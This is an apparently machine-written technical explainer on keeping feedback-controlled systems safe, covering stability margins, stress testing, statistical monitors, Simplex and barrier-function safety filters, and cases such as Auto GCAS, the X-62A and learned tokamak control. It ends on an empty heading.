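Suppose the control-room computer that keeps the invented shuttle in its lane has a gain K of 2 per second, and engineers have measured a delay T of 0.5 seconds. The loop is stable as long as K × T stays below 1.57. With this delay, the gain could rise to 3.14 per second, so the gain margin is a factor of 1.57. At the original gain, the delay could rise by 0.285 seconds, which is the delay margin. Engineers often express the delay margin as an angle, called the phase margin. At the frequency where the loop's gain is 1, a full cycle takes 3.14 seconds, so 0.285 seconds is about 33°.

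A loop can have a large gain margin and still tolerate little delay. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example of a loop that stays stable until its gain is multiplied by 3.6. Its phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, so it can tolerate only 0.285 seconds of extra delay, the same as the shuttle's loop.

Each margin also holds only if nothing else is wrong. If the shuttle's gain is 30% too high and its delay 0.12 seconds too long, each error is well within its own margin, but together they give 2.6 × 0.62 = 1.61, and the loop is unstable. In a more extreme example from Seiler and colleagues, the phase margin is 45° and the gain can vary from 0.2 to 2.1 times its intended value, yet a small change in both at once destabilises the loop. They warn that automated design can produce such controllers, because an optimiser may improve both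 margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined errors. They recommend the disk margin, which measures how much gain and phase can change together before the loop becomes unstable.

Margins also have to be larger where the model is less accurate. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design the controller. The model is accurate for slow movements but less so as they get faster, so a standard 45° margin may be enough for a slow controller but too small for a fast one.

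### Injecting faults

If the controller is a neural network, there may be no formula for its delay margin. Engineers can instead delay its inputs in the simulator by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds and see whether a small offset still dies out. The shuttle in the example would pass with 0.2 seconds of extra delay and fail with 0.3.

Lost messages have a different effect. Suppose the shuttle keeps following its last command when the network drops out, and that command was to move left at 20 cm per second because the shuttle was 10 cm too far right. In a two-second gap, the shuttle moves 40 cm and ends up 30 cm left of the middle. A frozen sensor is harder to notice, because messages keep arriving on time with the same distance in them. The shuttle keeps moving left, and a check for missing messages would not stop it.

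These tests show what a fault would do if it happened, but not how often it happens. They also cover only the faults that someone has listed. A list of 20 faults contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the effect of each combination may depend on when its faults start.

### Searching for failures

An optimiser can search for harmful combinations that engineers would be unlikely to try by hand. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or stay level. Their search algorithm chose the random events in a simulated encounter second by second, such as how each pilot turned or climbed. It earned a reward for bringing the aircraft close together and a larger one for doing so through probable events. Without the extra reward for probable events,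 it would mostly have found unrealistic failures, since almost any aircraft can hit another if its pilot is trying to.

The algorithm controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators and did not need access to the inner workings of ACAS X. Engineers could replay any failure from its list of seeds.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found 18 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which they counted as a near collision. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react. The instruction to climb was right when the system issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the aircraft was below the one it had to avoid. Late corrections make the shuttle swing through the same mechanism.

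The 18% is not a collision rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the algorithm then searched for one. A later prototype, tested without such a search on two large sets of simulated encounters, had near collisions in about 1.7 and 3.6 of every 10,000. The search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, which could mean either that none was possible or that the search missed it.

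The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side in 2,700 encounters and looked for cases in which only one failed. Among 27,000 flight paths, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and, in a separate search of the same size, 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The shuttle's developer could use such a comparison to find situations that version 3.1 handles worse than version 3.0, even if version 3.1 is safer overall.

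All these failures occurred in a simulator, where the radar had no noise and every pilot obeyed after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots less likely to swerve towards another aircraft, so some of the failures are even rarer in reality than the model implied. For the shuttle, a search could find a pattern of gusts about 2.3 seconds apart, in step with the shuttle's own swings. In a simulator without the delay, the shuttle has no such rhythm, and no pattern of gusts would build up a swing. Engineers should therefore let the optimiser vary the delays as well as the weather.

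### Simulating many units

Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near collisions in 25. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some of the 25 encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this problem, which the ACAS X team already knew about and was working on.

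A shuttle developer would need to simulate a line of shuttles to see braking grow from one to the next. To see a backlog of requests, the developer would need to simulate the whole fleet and its ten remote employees. The results still depend on how well the simulator represents each unit, and the simulation of seven cars on adaptive cruise control underestimated how much the slowdown grew. Simulated fleets also tend to consist of identical copies, whereas in a real fleet one shuttle may have worn brakes and another an older radio.

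### Real hardware in the loop

Tests with real hardware are slower because the equipment runs in real time, but they can reveal delays that nobody has written down. Suppose the camera, software, network and steering teams report delays that add up to 0.5 seconds. When engineers connect the actual parts to a simulated street, the response takes 0.8 seconds because each part also waits for the next one to be ready. At a gain of 2 per second, the longer delay is enough to make the loop unstable.

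On the test bench, though, the link between the simulator and the steering motor may add a delay of 0.05 seconds that would not occur on the street. A simulator that pauses until the hardware responds removes the delay that the engineers wanted to test. A radio on a quiet bench is also not exposed to heavy traffic on the town's mobile network, such as on the evening of a football match.

### Widening the envelope step by step

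Eventually somebody has to operate the real system under conditions in which it might become unstable. Aircraft engineers have long done this to test for flutter, a vibration in which the air flowing past a wing feeds energy into its movement. Above a certain speed the vibration grows instead of dying out, and it can break the wing. Test pilots therefore increase speed in steps. At each step, engineers make the structure vibrate and estimate how quickly the vibration decays before they allow a higher speed. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reviews several decades of equipment and algorithms for doing this.

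The shuttle's developer could do the same on a track. If the steering rule stays the same, the shuttle moves sideways faster as it drives faster, so its effective gain rises in proportion to speed. With a gain of 2 per second at 36 km/h and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the damping is 37% at 29 km/h, 23% at 36, 13% at 43 and 5% at 50. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero at about 55 km/h, close to the true limit of 57. A line through the first two reaches zero at about 48. Both estimates are below the true limit, which is the safe side, but damping can also fall more steeply just beyond the last test than it did before, so the steps should get smaller as damping falls.

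Engineers also traditionally leave a margin for error, according to Tech Briefs, which publishes summaries of engineering research. They end the flight envelope where the damping trend suggests that flutter may be near, with a 15% margin. For the shuttle, this would mean a limit of about 47 km/h. Another Tech Briefs article lists five ways to predict the flutter speed from tests at lower speeds, including extrapolation of damping. All five were valid in theory and worked in simple cases, but nobody had thoroughly evaluated them in flight until NASA built a test wing for the purpose.

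A controller can extend the operating envelope. NASA (2023) reports flying a research aircraft, the X-56A, beyond its flutter speed by using active feedback to suppress the vibration. Above that speed, the aircraft relies on the controller for stability, so a sensor failure has worse consequences than at lower speeds.

This test depends least on the simulator of all the tests before release. But it shows only what happens under the conditions on the test day, and a track test with one shuttle at 36 km/h provides no evidence about how twenty shuttles would behave in a line.

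### Residuals and the cumulative sum

Once the shuttle is in service, its computer can run a model alongside the real vehicle and compare the two. The residual is the difference between observed and predicted behaviour. Suppose the model predicts each stopping distance, and the developer scales the residual so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. A positive residual means that the shuttle travelled farther than predicted before stopping.

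A simple monitor would raise an alarm when one residual exceeds 3. It would be slow to notice brakes that have become slightly worse, because each stop still looks normal by itself. The cumulative-sum test adds the evidence up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Here r is the residual. The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the threshold h sets how much evidence triggers an alarm. In the following series, k is 0.5, h is 5, and the brakes deteriorate from the fifth stop onwards.

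| Stop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual r | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes at the tenth stop, five stops after the brakes began to deteriorate, although no single residual was above 2.1.

A manual from the statistics company SAS tabulates the average number of samples before an alarm. For k = 0.5 the values are:

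| Change in the average residual | h = 4 | h = 5 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 335 | 931 | 2,553 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 27 | 38 | 51 |
| 1 standard deviation | 8.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Raising h from 5 to 6 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation change by only two samples. How long 931 samples last depends on how often the shuttle takes one. At 300 stops a day, each shuttle would produce a false alarm about every three days. If the monitor used the lane position ten times a second instead, there would be one about every 93 seconds. Readings this close together are also correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table's values, which assume independent samples.

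The test detects small oscillations poorly. A swing to the right produces positive residuals and a swing to the left negative ones, so S rises and then falls back. With ten readings a second and a swing every three seconds, an oscillation as large as the normal spread would raise S only to about 3 each time, ignoring noise. Engineers can instead use the absolute value of the residual or measure the oscillation directly.

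### Estimating damping

When a disturbance makes a system swing, the heights of successive peaks show how stable it is. If A₁ and A₂ are the heights of two neighbouring peaks on the same side,

δ = ln(A₁/A₂) and damping = δ/√(4π² + δ²).

Suppose the power on a long transmission line oscillates after a disturbance, with successive peaks 100, 80 and 64 megawatts above normal. The logarithmic decrement δ is then ln(100/80), or 0.223, and the damping ratio is about 3.5%. If the peaks grew instead, as they did in western North America in 1996, both would be negative.

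Grid operators make such estimates with devices that measure voltage and current tens of times a second and timestamp each measurement using satellite time. Because the clocks are synchronised, operators can compare swings at places a thousand kilometres apart and see which groups of generators are moving against each other.

Estimating damping accurately takes time. If each peak height may be wrong by 5%, an estimate from two neighbouring peaks has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 1% damping from zero. Using peaks five swings apart reduces the error to about 0.2 points. At 0.2 cycles per second, the frequency of one of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout, five swings last 25 seconds. By comparison, the grid in 1996 broke up 75 seconds after its generators began to fail.

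The formula also assumes that nothing keeps pushing the system. If a faulty converter feeds a steady oscillation into the grid, the peaks stay the same height and the estimated damping is zero, even if the grid would settle within seconds of disconnecting the converter. An operator who mistook this for a weak grid might connect more lines instead of looking for the faulty device.

### Slower recovery as an early warning

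Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability. The shuttle's swings, for instance, take about seven times as long to halve with a delay of 0.75 seconds as with 0.6 seconds. An operator who tracked this halving time could notice the network slowing before the shuttle became unstable.

Slow recovery leaves traces in the data even when there is no clear disturbance to measure. Suppose each deviation is φ times the one before, plus new random noise. The variance of the deviations is then 1/(1 − φ²) times the variance of the noise. With φ = 0.5 it is 1.3 times as large, and with φ = 0.9, where recovery is slower, it is 5.3 times as large. A monitor can therefore check whether successive deviations are becoming both more alike and larger.

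Either sign can appear for harmless reasons. A windy week makes deviations larger even when the loop is as stable as before, and longer gusts make successive readings more alike. A monitor that requires both signs will raise fewer false alarms, but a week of long, strong gusts could still trigger it.

Sudden changes produce no warning. In the simulation of the 1996 grid, disconnecting a single line made the damping negative, with no gradual decline beforehand. The delay could likewise jump from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds if the shuttle switched to a busier radio mast. Slower recovery is therefore a useful warning when the cause is gradual, such as wear or growing network traffic, and the operator has enough data to estimate the recovery rate before the system reaches the limit.

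### Conformal prediction and the system's own actions

A monitor needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose the shuttle predicts where pedestrians will walk, and the developer has recorded how far 99 pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths. For 90% confidence, the developer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next pedestrian has at least a 90% probability of staying within 0.8 metres of the predicted path.

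The guarantee requires that the new pedestrian is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that all 100 could have come in any order. That condition fails when the shuttle uses the result, because with a smaller safety zone it drives closer to people, and they react differently from those in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this kind of change an endogenous distribution shift, because it comes from a change in the system's own controller.

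*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction deliberately ignored this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the predicted zone 90% of the time. With a zone of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only once, the share fell to nearly zero. With recalibration after every change in the car's driving, it still fell to nearly zero at first and recovered only after the zone had stopped changing. The stated 90% therefore could not be relied on, although a pedestrian who leaves the zone is not necessarily hit, especially one who moves away from cars.

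The paper's own method adds an allowance before each change in driving, equal to the size of the change multiplied by a limit on how strongly the surroundings can react to it. With this allowance, the zone settled at about 0.78 metres and the share stayed at the target. The developer has to start with a zone known to be safe and must either know the limit or estimate it from data, which is difficult when the limit depends on how children near a school react.

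The recalibration is itself a feedback loop. The zone affects the driving, the driving affects the pedestrians, and their behaviour determines the next zone. The proof that the zone settles requires a loop gain below one third. In a second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used a gain of 0.6, and the zone still settled. Ordinary conformal prediction did not collapse in this simulation either. The other drones had trained together to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly depended on how the first one flew.

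*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two other lines of research. One reweights recorded cases to match the new behaviour, and the other keeps adjusting as results arrive. The second may give a weaker guarantee than it seems to. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one recent method of this type guarantees only the long-run average. A monitor that is right 90% of the time over a year could therefore be wrong throughout five weeks of ice.

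### Monitors for learned controllers

A learned controller can also fail because it meets a situation unlike those in its training, and recent monitors look for signs of this inside the controller. The monitor in Römer, Kobras and colleagues' *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks whether the robot's observations differ from those in successful runs and whether the controller's choice of action is uncertain. It measures this uncertainty by sampling many possible actions from the controller and calculating their entropy. The entropy is low if the actions cluster around a few clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, and high if they do not. The monitor raises an alarm only if both signs persist over a short period.

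Römer and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They set its thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Overall, the monitor flagged about 91% of failed runs, on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. It also flagged about 35% of successful runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, was 0.78 overall and ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

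With a more cautious threshold, the monitor flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it flagged almost every failure but also 95% of the successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can also have an excellent detection time and still be useless if it raises the alarm immediately in every run.

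The mathematical guarantee only limits how often the monitor flags successful runs under familiar conditions. It does not limit how often the monitor misses failures, because the researchers set the thresholds without any examples of failure. It also does not apply to the type of threshold that produced the 91%.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors flag robot failures when conditions differ from those of calibration, as they may in service. The robots followed instructions in ordinary language, and the tests changed the lighting, added clutter or introduced new objects. Monitors were rated by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the monitor flags. On a real robot running a model called π0, an existing monitor scored 0.41, whereas a rule that predicted failure every time would have scored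 0.73, partly because more than half of the runs failed.

The researchers then added runs with deliberate changes, such as distracting objects and reworded instructions, to the data for training and calibrating the monitor. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the trivial rule. With another model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Adding such runs takes little effort, but developers can vary only the conditions they think of.

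Combining monitors for different kinds of failure is another option. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's actions have become erratic and uses an AI model that interprets images to judge whether the robot is making progress. According to the paper, failures may not all fit these two categories, combining detectors can add false alarms, and Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

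Failures are much rarer in a shuttle service than in these experiments, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 is heading for a failure, and a monitor performs as well as the one that flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes. In 100,000 trips it would catch 91 of the 100 failures and raise about 35,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 385 would be real, so the shuttle's response to an alarm has to be safe and cause little enough disruption to be carried out on about a third of all trips.

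## Controlling the system while it runs

When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to change the shuttle's commands, often faster than a person could. Run-time assurance checks each command from an unproven controller and replaces or adjusts the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that it works the same way whatever the main controller is, so engineers can update a neural-network controller without verifying the protection again. But the protection relies on a model of the vehicle and needs enough time to act.

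### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but unproven main controller, a simpler backup that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the shuttle, the main controller could be a neural network and the backup a program that brakes in a straight line. Ten times a second, they would go through these steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as keeping the present speed.
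2. The decision module predicts where the shuttle would be a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the shuttle safely from there.
4. If so, the shuttle follows the command. If not, the backup takes over at once, while it can still stop in time.

The third step matters most. A shuttle travelling at 15 metres per second, 5 metres from a parked van, has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that state onward. The decision module has to switch to the backup while the shuttle is still in a recoverable state.

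Suppose the operator wants to use the ring road, where the shuttle would drive at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). If the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, to stop. It also travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over at the first check that finds the van less than 20.25 metres ahead.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the vehicle can simulate the backup manoeuvre as it drives. Hobbs and colleagues note that advance calculation may be impossible for complex systems. Onboard simulation handles changing surroundings better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

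*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's proposals during operation, so the backup need not be verified in advance and can itself be a neural network. The vehicle keeps the last plan that passed the check and carries it out if the next proposal fails. In one case study, the system provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though its neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The proof depends on the accuracy of the checker's model of the aircraft.

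The decision module and the backup also have to keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all three programs run on one computer and it freezes, none of them can brake. Running them on separate hardware helps, and so do regular "heartbeat" signals that show when a component has stopped. Bloomfield and colleagues' safety-case template for monitors includes a health guard, along with guards for the environment and the system's behaviour.

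In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, which was based on the Simplex design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a second version in 2021 allowed other designs. They also advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra components need testing and can fail.

### Safety filters

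A safety filter adjusts a command only as much as safety requires, so it can act more gently than a switch. The engineer first defines a function h(x) that is positive or zero in safe states. For the shuttle approaching the van, h can be the spare distance, which is the distance d to the van minus the distance needed to stop:

h = d − v²/(2 × 6).

The filter then allows only commands u that satisfy the barrier condition

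h'(x, u) ≥ −a h(x).

Here h' is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and a limits how quickly the shuttle may use it up. Under this condition, h can fall quickly when it is large but cannot fall when it is zero, so a shuttle that starts with h above zero and always meets the condition never runs out of stopping distance. If there is always a command within the vehicle's limits that satisfies the condition, engineers call h a control barrier function.

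To meet the condition, the shuttle must brake at no less than 6 × (1 − ah/v) metres per second squared. The table shows the result for v = 15 metres per second and a = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the van | Spare distance h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 48.75 m | 30 m | None |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

If the main controller already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing. With a = 5 per second, it would step in only at 21.75 metres, almost as late and as abruptly as the Simplex switch. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for industrial systems in which a single parameter sets how early and how abruptly the filter steps in. The paper also presents a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

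The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outsiders can program over the internet, uses such filters to prevent collisions, so its operators do not have to check the submitted programs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safe states are easy to calculate in advance because the robots' movements are planned with a very simple model. A shuttle on a wet road is harder to model, so its safe states are harder to calculate.

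An extra term can cover a bounded model error. If the true h' may be lower than the model's by at most δ, the condition becomes

h'(model) − δ ≥ −a h(x).

Suppose the van may be rolling towards the shuttle at up to 1 metre per second, so δ = 1. The filter now starts to brake with 32 metres to spare instead of 30. But when h reaches zero, the condition requires braking at 6.4 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The van can roll 2.5 metres in the 2.5 seconds the shuttle takes to stop, so the engineer also has to subtract 2.5 metres from h.

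### When the protection uses the wrong model

Both the switch and the filter rely on the shuttle braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it brakes at only 4, its stopping distance from 15 metres per second is 15²/(2 × 4), or 28.1 metres. If the backup starts braking 18.75 metres from the van, the shuttle hits the van at 31 km/h, even though every program has met its specification.

The developer may have taken the figure of 6 from the simulator that produced the rest of the safety case. If so, the backup has the same error as the tests, and simulating the two together won't reveal it. An assessor should ask for the brake measurements behind the figure. Assuming 4 throughout avoids the collision, but makes the backup intervene 9.4 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

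Newer filters estimate which model is right while the system runs. *LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps a finite list of possible models and ranks them by how well they predicted recent behaviour. A single setting determines whether the filter accounts for only the best-fitting model, all of them, or something in between. In simulation and on a small drone and a miniature racing car, it adapted to sudden wind reversals, an unmodelled load and a change of tyres. Filters that used a fixed model, accounted for every model, or adapted continuously became unsafe or too cautious in these tests.

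This approach would help the shuttle only if its list of models included one close enough to the real brakes. Driving at constant speed also reveals little about the brakes, so the first evidence of wet leaves might come during an emergency stop. A short brake test at each bus stop would provide some evidence earlier.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses data to certify the size of the extra term, which is a margin for model error. Its statistical method is closely related to the bets against a failure rate, so engineers can inspect the results at any time.

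Noisy measurements can also make a filter fail. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports tests in which standard filters without an extra buffer kept the system safe in only 64% of runs. Smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter reduced this to zero, because the command no longer appeared in the condition that was supposed to restrict it. One version of the paper's method, which has the smoothing built in, kept the system safe in 92% of runs with a 5 cm buffer. Its delay postponed the hardest braking.

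A filter can also bring a system close to instability while keeping it within its limits. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) analyses a filter that keeps an aircraft's pitch rate within bounds. While the filter was active, the phase margin approached 0° and the gain margin approached a factor of 1, so almost any extra delay could have made the aircraft oscillate. Developers should therefore measure stability margins with the filter active as well as inactive.

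### The time budget

Suppose a deviation doubles every 2 seconds. It takes four doublings, or 8 seconds, to grow from 1 to a limit of 16. If a monitor raises the alarm at 4, half of that time has gone and 4 seconds are left. In general,

time left = doubling time × log₂(limit/alarm level).

Within that time, the system has to confirm the alarm, choose a response and carry it out. An onboard switch that takes 0.1 seconds and brakes that take another 0.5 would be fast enough, but a remote employee who needs 30 seconds would be too slow. Lowering the alarm level from 4 to 2 adds only one doubling time, or 2 seconds, and causes more false alarms. If the deviation doubled every 0.2 seconds instead, an alarm at 4 would leave 0.4 seconds.

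The correction also has to be strong enough to outpace the deviation's growth. A deviation x that doubles every 2 seconds grows at about 0.35x per second. If the steering can reduce it by at most 3 units per second, it cannot stop the growth once x exceeds about 8.7. The limit is then 8.7 rather than 16, and the alarm at 4 leaves only 2.2 seconds to start correcting.

Corrections that keep arriving late can themselves cause oscillations. For this deviation, a correction proportional to the latest measurement can restore stability only if the delay is less than 1/0.35, or about 2.9 seconds, whatever the gain.

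Online control can help when the sensors reveal the deviation early enough, the response fits into the remaining time, and the correction is strong enough to bring the system to a safe state. Otherwise, the design has to change. Engineers can fit stronger actuators, leave more room before the limit, or slow the deviation's growth by shortening delays or lowering the gain.

The backup must not share the cause of the problem either. When the control-room computer steers the shuttle with a gain of 2 per second and a delay of 1 second, the swings double about every 4 seconds, so an alarm at 20 cm would leave about 8 seconds before they reached 80 cm. An onboard computer with a delay of 0.1 seconds could take over in that time, and the swings would die out. A second control-room computer on the same mobile network would not help, because it would have the same delay.

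### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a long-serving example of run-time assurance. The main controller here is a human pilot. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground shown on a digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

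In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

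In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system existed, 34 F-16s had ground collisions between 1992 and 2004 and 24 people died, according to an Air Force engineer quoted by DefenceTalk. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions.

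These rescues happened in real aircraft, so they are better evidence than simulated ones. But we cannot tell from a count of rescues how often the system failed to act, or whether some of the pilots would have recovered without it. The 98% figure also comes from the developer.

Avoiding the ground suits run-time assurance unusually well because the terrain is fixed and mapped, engineers know how an F-16 responds to a pull-up, and one manoeuvre is enough. A shuttle has to predict how pedestrians will move, and they may step forward or back when it brakes. Auto GCAS's success therefore supports this architecture, but gives no failure rate that the shuttle's safety case could use.

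### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing flight software. AI agents have flown it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the military research agency DARPA. The agents began in simulated dogfights, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that these early agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

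AI agents first flew the real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the team had no major problems but found differences from the simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

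Safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to AFRL, the aircraft's safety trip system lets engineers revise an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

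The flights show that independent protection makes it possible to test unproven software in a dangerous setting, but they are much weaker evidence that the software is safe without that protection. Even if no safety pilot had needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing an intervention would be about 13% per flight. That calculation also assumes that every flight used the same software, but the software changed during the testing. The officials would not say how often the AI won, but the number of interventions matters more for a safety case.

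### Learned control of fusion plasma

In a tokamak, magnetic coils hold a hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, inside a ring-shaped vessel. Some useful plasma shapes are unstable and need constant corrections, much faster than a person could make them. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in a simulator, then used them on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The networks adjusted 19 coils 10,000 times a second and produced several plasma shapes without further training on the real machine.

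To allow for the simulator's weaknesses, the researchers varied uncertain plasma properties during training and discouraged the network from entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. In the experiments, a conventional controller first formed the plasma, and control switched to the network at a set time. In Simplex, by contrast, control switches to the simpler controller in an emergency.

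Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of model in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a network on past experiments at DIII-D, an American tokamak, to predict a disturbance that can end the plasma. A second network learned to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape so that the predicted risk stayed below a threshold. In live experiments, the second network kept the plasma stable under conditions where the disturbance was likely.

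Both projects show that a learned controller can manage a fast instability that engineers know about and have modeled. Neither tests what happens when the model omits the instability. Failure was also tolerable at these research machines, but a sudden loss of plasma in a much larger tokamak could damage the vessel.

### Needless interventions

People switch off safety systems that get in their way. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. The Air Force therefore ranked preventing collisions last among its three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

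To find out when an intervention becomes a nuisance, engineers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. If the system acts later than that, an alert pilot would already have acted. The shuttle's developer could similarly record how late attentive drivers brake on the same routes.

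A more accurate model also reduces needless braking, because the filter can allow a larger set of safe states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) cautions that the number of interventions also depends on the filter's design. Engineers should therefore test whether the filter prevents collisions and also count how often it intervenes in ordinary traffic.

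### Oscillation between controllers

Suppose the backup controller brakes for a tenth of a second, and the decision module then classifies the shuttle as recoverable again. The main controller accelerates, the backup controller brakes again, and passengers are thrown back and forth several times a second. Such rapid switching can make the whole system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

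Engineers can set different thresholds for switching in each direction. The backup might take over when the spare distance reaches zero and hand back control only when that distance exceeds 5 metres. Another remedy is a minimum time under the backup, called a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time to ensure that the system has settled before the main controller returns.

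A filter avoids abrupt switching by changing commands gradually. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters can still chatter, with their commands jumping rapidly back and forth. It suggests Simplex as an alternative for systems with little computing power. The developer should therefore test either design with realistic noise and delays.

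### A stop that is itself dangerous

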